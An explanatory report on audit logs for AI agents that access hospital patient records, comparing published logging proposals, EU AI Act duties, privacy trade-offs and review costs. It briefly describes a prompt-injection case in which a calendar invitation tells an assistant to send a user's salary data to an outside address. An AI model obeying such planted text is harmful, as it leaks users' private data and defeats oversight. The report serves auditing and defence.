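| 5 | 10:02:33 | Save the draft letter in the chart | Allowed |

The doctor then corrects a dose in the draft and approves the letter.

An auditor would probably want to know more about call 4. A log with the same four columns as the Epic entries from the neonatal unit might contain only this:

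| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:18 | letter-agent | 5120 | Access denied |

The entry doesn't show that doctor-82 had asked for a letter, that the agent tried to open an old psychiatric note, or why the system refused. The agent may have misunderstood its task, followed a hidden instruction, or needed a document the hospital had forgotten to give it access to.

### Nine fields and the questions they answer

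| Field | The auditor's question |
|---|---|
| Task, and who assigned it | What was the agent supposed to do, and for whom? |
| Agent, model and configuration version | Which software acted, and has it changed since? |
| Delegation chain | Through whom did the authority pass? |
| Permission in force and policy version | What could the agent have reached at that moment? |
| Tool call with its arguments | What exactly did the agent request? |
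| Decision and the rule applied | Did the system allow it, and why? |
| Data returned or changed | What did the agent receive or alter? |
| Human approval | Who agreed, and what had they seen? |
| Links to other steps | What came before this call, and what followed? |

The task field should contain the doctor's exact words, along with details that software can compare with each call, such as the patient number and document type. The hospital should take the doctor's identity from the login, not from the agent's account of who asked. If an agent works on a schedule, the entry can name the employee responsible for the schedule. Many organizations could not fill in this field today. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

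The version field should cover the language model, the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does. If one version is faulty, the hospital can then find every letter it produced, just as a prison that numbers the versions of its release-date formula can find every date a faulty version produced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a log that links changes to a model and its deployment with the approvals and waivers behind them. The entry for a tool call would then need only a version number, which an auditor could use to look up who had approved that version.

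The delegation chain for this letter is short because the doctor delegated directly to the agent. If the letter agent had asked another agent to search the chart, the chain would list both agents. The design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would not let anyone remove or reorder the earlier names.

Each entry can give the limits on the agent's authority and the version of the access policy. An auditor can work out the effective permission from those, which avoids copying a list of 40,000 charts into every entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also log each change in the agent's authority, with the old and new limits, what triggered the change and who was responsible. In their example, a user's approval lets an agent that could only read a calendar write to it as well. An auditor could replay these entries to find out what authority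 the agent had at any point during its work. The hospital would still need its ordinary log of administrators' changes to roles and groups, because Kühlewind and Birkholz don't list those among the changes to record.

Arguments are the details an agent sends with a call. They show whether the agent requested two laboratory values or every field in the chart. For a payment, they would include the payee and the amount.

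The decision field must record both the decision and the rule behind it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the system to log a refusal before the action could have run, because an entry written afterwards is not evidence that the refusal stopped anything. For high-risk systems, the paper's format requires two entries for any action that changes data outside the agent, one for the decision and one for the result.

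When an agent reads data, the entry should list each document the system returned, with its version number. When an agent or a person changes data, the entry should give the old and new values. If doctor-82 lowers a dose in the agent's draft from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, the log should contain both doses and the doctor's name. Otherwise, if the dose harms the patient, an auditor could not tell whether the doctor or the agent chose it.

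An approval is evidence only about what the approver saw. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the delegation. The hospital could save a copy of what the approval screen showed. If doctor-82 saw the letter but not the medication list, the approval doesn't show that anyone compared the two. Surapani and colleagues also note that a digital signature can prove whose key signed an approval, but not that the person understood and intended its effects.

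Each entry needs the task number and references to the material the agent had already received, so that an auditor can reconstruct the steps. An entry can't list steps that come after it, so the auditor finds those by searching for entries that refer back to it.

### The refused call in full

With all nine fields, the entry for call 4 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Task 3318, "Draft a discharge letter for patient 5120", from doctor-82 at 10:01:50 |
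| Software | letter-agent 4.2, with its model version and configuration 31 |
| Delegation chain | doctor-82, then letter-agent |
| Permission in force | Read documents from the current stay and save one draft, for patient 5120 only, until 10:31; access policy 7.3 |
| Tool call | Read document P-88, a psychiatric note from May 2019, patient 5120 |
| Decision | Refused before the system opened the note; rule 14, "current stay only" |
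| Data returned or changed | None |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Links | Task 3318; the agent had received the stay summary (version 3), laboratory results and medication list |

The auditor can now open the three documents that the agent received. Suppose the stay summary contains the line "Mood stable, see psychiatry note of May 2019", and the other two documents don't mention the note. Then the agent probably followed an ordinary cross-reference. The refusal was correct under rule 14, and doctor-82 could still open the note personally if the letter needed it.

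An attack could produce a very similar entry. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email, and the system refuses both because neither is part of the task. The system can do this without recognizing the sentence as malicious, but the auditor needs a record connecting the attempts to the invitation to tell this attack from a harmless cross-reference.

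The patient's psychiatric history could still end up in the letter despite the refusal, because the agent could infer a diagnosis from a drug on the medication list, such as lithium. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits what an agent may learn by combining several permitted answers. An auditor can look for such inferences afterwards by comparing the saved letter with everything the agent received, but only if the log lists all of it.

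### What the published proposals include

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal and Sharif's are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, not standards, and both expire in early 2027 unless renewed. Kühlewind works for the telecommunications company Ericsson and Birkholz for the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Sharif works for CyberSecAI and also wrote the security protocol that Sharif's format is designed to complement. The table compares the sample entries and field lists in the two drafts with the fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend logging.

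| Field | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and who assigned it | User's request and identity | No field for the person; optional hash of the input | Task, prompt or instruction |
| Software version | Agent's identity; optional proof of what was running | Agent version; model optional | Not listed |
| Delegation chain | From the user to the latest agent | Only handoffs between agents | Full chain |
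| Permission in force | Limits, expiry and each change | Optional policy reference | Limits, expiry and token contents |
| Arguments | Not in the sample entry | Hash only | Included, with sensitive parts removed |
| Decision and rule | Not in the sample entry | Outcome; reason for refusal optional | Outcome and rule |
| Data returned | Hash preferred | Hash only | Included |
| Old and new values of data | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
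| Human approval | Approvals and refusals | Overrides; optional hash of what the person received | Approval status |
| Links | Task number and the event behind the call | Session number and previous entry | Causes and sources of each call |

The proposals share the principle that an agent's own log should not be the only record of its actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each outside service to log the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Sharif lets agents without a verified identity keep their own logs but recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, for agents with one. The comparison of two logs in the previous section depends on this separation.

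They differ most on who was responsible. None of the 12 fields that Sharif requires in every entry identifies the person who assigned the task. The draft's sample log covers a £500 payment in six entries. It includes the policy that allowed the payment, the result of a sanctions check and the model's stated confidence of 0.97, but not the payee or the person who asked for the payment. The payee may be among the arguments, but the log contains only a hash of them. A bank auditor would need other records to establish on whose authority the money moved.

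The links also differ. Sharif's links point to the previous entry, which for call 4 would be the answer to call 3, while the link in Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample points to the user's request. Neither would lead an auditor directly to the stay summary from call 1. The links that Surapani and colleagues recommend could, because they cover the sources of the material the agent used, but the review calls these the most expensive records to keep and search.

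A prison would need to add the old and new values of changed data to any of the three. Kühlewind and Birkholz log an agent's old and new permissions, but not the old and new values of the data it changes.

Nobody has yet shown how well these designs work in practice. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders and say their design needs a detailed security analysis. They also say the design does not help if an outside service refuses to log what happened, or if everyone who runs part of the system colludes. Sharif credits the rule about logging refusals in advance to comments from independent developers who built working software on the first version, but gives no results from that software. Surapani and colleagues applied their own requirements to three system designs, none of which was an audited system in everyday use.

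To test whether the fuller entries help auditors, a hospital could plant 20 improper accesses in a copy of its systems, give one group of auditors the conventional log and another group the fuller entries, and compare how many of the improper accesses each group found and how long it took. The results would also show which fields the auditors never used.

### What Article 12 requires, and when

The EU AI Act will make logging a legal duty for some of these systems. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and help the organizations using it monitor its operation.

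The requirement does not apply yet. It will cover the high-risk uses in the law's Annex III from December 2, 2027, and AI in products regulated under Annex I from August 2, 2028 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026). The EU postponed the first date from August 2, 2026, in an amending law that took effect on July 27 (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Sharif's draft, dated three weeks later, still gives the old date.

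Article 12 sets minimum contents for logs only in its third paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. These include the period of use, the reference database and the people who verified a match. Sharif's compliance checklist presents these items as general requirements. It also places a six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 12, but that minimum is in Article 19, which applies to the companies that provide the systems (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Six months is short for auditing access. The intruder at Memorial used a former employee's login for a year, so if logs had been kept for only six months, half of the evidence would have been gone by the end.

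Standards could eventually specify what the record must contain, because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows an official European standard. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European Parliament's timeline lists the others as still in development.

It is also unclear how much of an agent's work the logs will have to cover. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. That is a good reason to log approvals and delegation, but Article 12 does not mention either, and a regulator might accept logs without them.

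The letter agent may not be high-risk under the AI Act. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system can work in a field listed in Annex III without being high-risk, since the law exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work that do not materially influence a decision, unless they involve profiling people. Drafting a letter for a doctor to check might be exempt. The hospital would still have reasons to keep the nine fields, because its existing duties to log and review access to patients' records do not depend on the Act.

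### A second store of patient data

An investigator would often want the full text of every prompt, document and answer. But in the discharge letter case, a full-text log would contain the patient's laboratory results, medicines and draft letter. Across thousands of patients, that log would become a second medical record system, probably with fewer protections than the first. In a prison, the log of an agent that transcribes phone calls could contain a witness's address.

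Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from audit entries and replaces them with hashes. An auditor can read what the agent received only if the hospital keeps the original elsewhere.

Hashing is also a poor way to hide short identifiers. If a call's only argument is one of 40,000 chart numbers, anyone who knows the format can hash all 40,000 and see which one matches. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a typical entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so this would take about four seconds. If the arguments also included one of 50 document types, it would take less than four minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents such guessing, but auditors then need access to the key.

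Hashing works better for long texts than for patient numbers. An access log already identifies the patient, and an auditor can't do much without it. For documents that the record system keeps permanently, the agent's log can give the document and version numbers instead of copying the text. The hospital then only needs to store material that exists nowhere else, such as the doctor's request, web pages that may change, and drafts that the agent discarded.

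Redaction removes names and other sensitive details before the system stores a text. A colleague could still recognize a patient with a rare disease from the diagnosis alone. Software that removes too much could also delete the hidden instruction an investigator is looking for. Sharif suggests hashing the full text before redaction, which would let the hospital prove later that an original copy from another source was genuine.

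Split access keeps the text but limits who can read it. Routine reviewers would see the nine fields, while the full prompts and drafts would be in a separate encrypted store. To open them, an investigator would need a case number and a second person's approval, and the system would log the opening like any other access to a chart. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive content so that only a particular auditor can read it. Surapani and colleagues describe a cryptographic proof that would show an action was within policy without revealing who was involved, but consider it a research problem for tasks that pass through several agents.

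Even the links between records can reveal private information. If a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy all store the same task number, they can more easily combine their records about a patient. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each outside service a different number, or replacing the chain of names with a code that only the hospital can look up. An auditor at the insurer would then need the hospital's help to follow the chain.

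The hospital would probably do best to keep identifiers readable, refer to documents instead of copying them, and use split access for everything else. It should also delete the full texts sooner than the nine fields, because reviewers need the fields for years, while most investigations that require a prompt's full text will begin within months.

### What the agent's reasoning can explain

Many language models write out reasoning before they act. Before call 4, the agent might have written, "Psychiatric history is relevant to discharge planning, so I should check the 2019 note." An investigator who read this would know to look for a mention of the note in the documents from earlier calls, which could save a lot of time.

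But the model generated that sentence too, so it doesn't prove why the agent made the call. The agent may have requested the note because of the line in the stay summary, and might have written the same sentence if the line had been a planted instruction. The model's stated confidence in Sharif's sample payment has the same weakness. An auditor should treat the model's reasoning as a lead to check, as Société Générale's staff should have treated Kerviel's explanations.

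Rerunning the step is a better test of the cause. Suppose the hospital gives the agent the same request and documents 20 times, and the agent asks for the psychiatric note in 18 runs. With the line about the note removed from the summary, it asks in one run out of 20. That would be strong evidence that the line usually prompts the agent to ask for the note, but it could not prove that the line did so in the original run. The test requires the full original inputs, the same model version and the same tools, so it may be impossible if the hospital kept only hashes of the inputs or the supplier has withdrawn the model.

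Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow the log to include the model's reasoning where the model exposes it, while Sharif includes only an optional hash of the reasoning, which explains nothing unless someone also keeps the text. Reasoning can repeat anything in the patient's chart, so it belongs in the restricted store with the prompts. If the hospital can keep only the reasoning or the inputs, it should keep the inputs, because an auditor can check an explanation against them.

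### Storage and review for 10,000 calls a day

Suppose a hospital's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, enough for 2,000 letters at five calls each. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes for an entry that includes optional fields. With two entries per call, one for the decision and one for the result, the log would grow by up to 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. Sharif also estimates that hashing and signing an entry takes two milliseconds, so a day's entries would take 40 seconds.

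Keeping the full text takes more space, but a year of it still fits on an ordinary disk. If the prompts, documents and answers average 100 kilobytes per call, they add one gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year. The reasons to store less therefore mostly concern privacy rather than cost.

Reviewing the entries costs more. Software can do much of this work by using the task field to check whether the patient in each call matches the patient in the task. People would mainly examine mismatches and refusals. If the system refuses 2% of calls, one reviewer would need nearly seven hours to examine each day's 200 refusals at two minutes each. If it refuses one call in five, as in the letter example, there would be 2,000 refusals a day, and the hospital would need eight reviewers.

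Grouping refusals by rule can reduce the reviewer's work. If 1,500 of the 2,000 refusals come from rule 14 and concern old notes mentioned in stay summaries, the reviewer can check a few dozen, and the hospital can then change the agent's instructions so that it stops requesting those notes. The reviewer should still separately check any rule 14 refusal that came after the agent read an outside document, since a request caused by a planted instruction could be missed among the routine ones.

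Software will miss some improper access, such as an agent reading more of the right patient's chart than it needed to write a letter. Reviewers can look for this in a random sample of letters. Checking 20 letters a day at ten minutes each takes over three hours. If the agent writes 2,000 letters a day and one in 1,000 involves such access, the sample would find a case about every 50 days, after roughly 100 had occurred. The hospital could find cases sooner by sampling more heavily from new agent versions and from letters for which the agent read unusually many documents.
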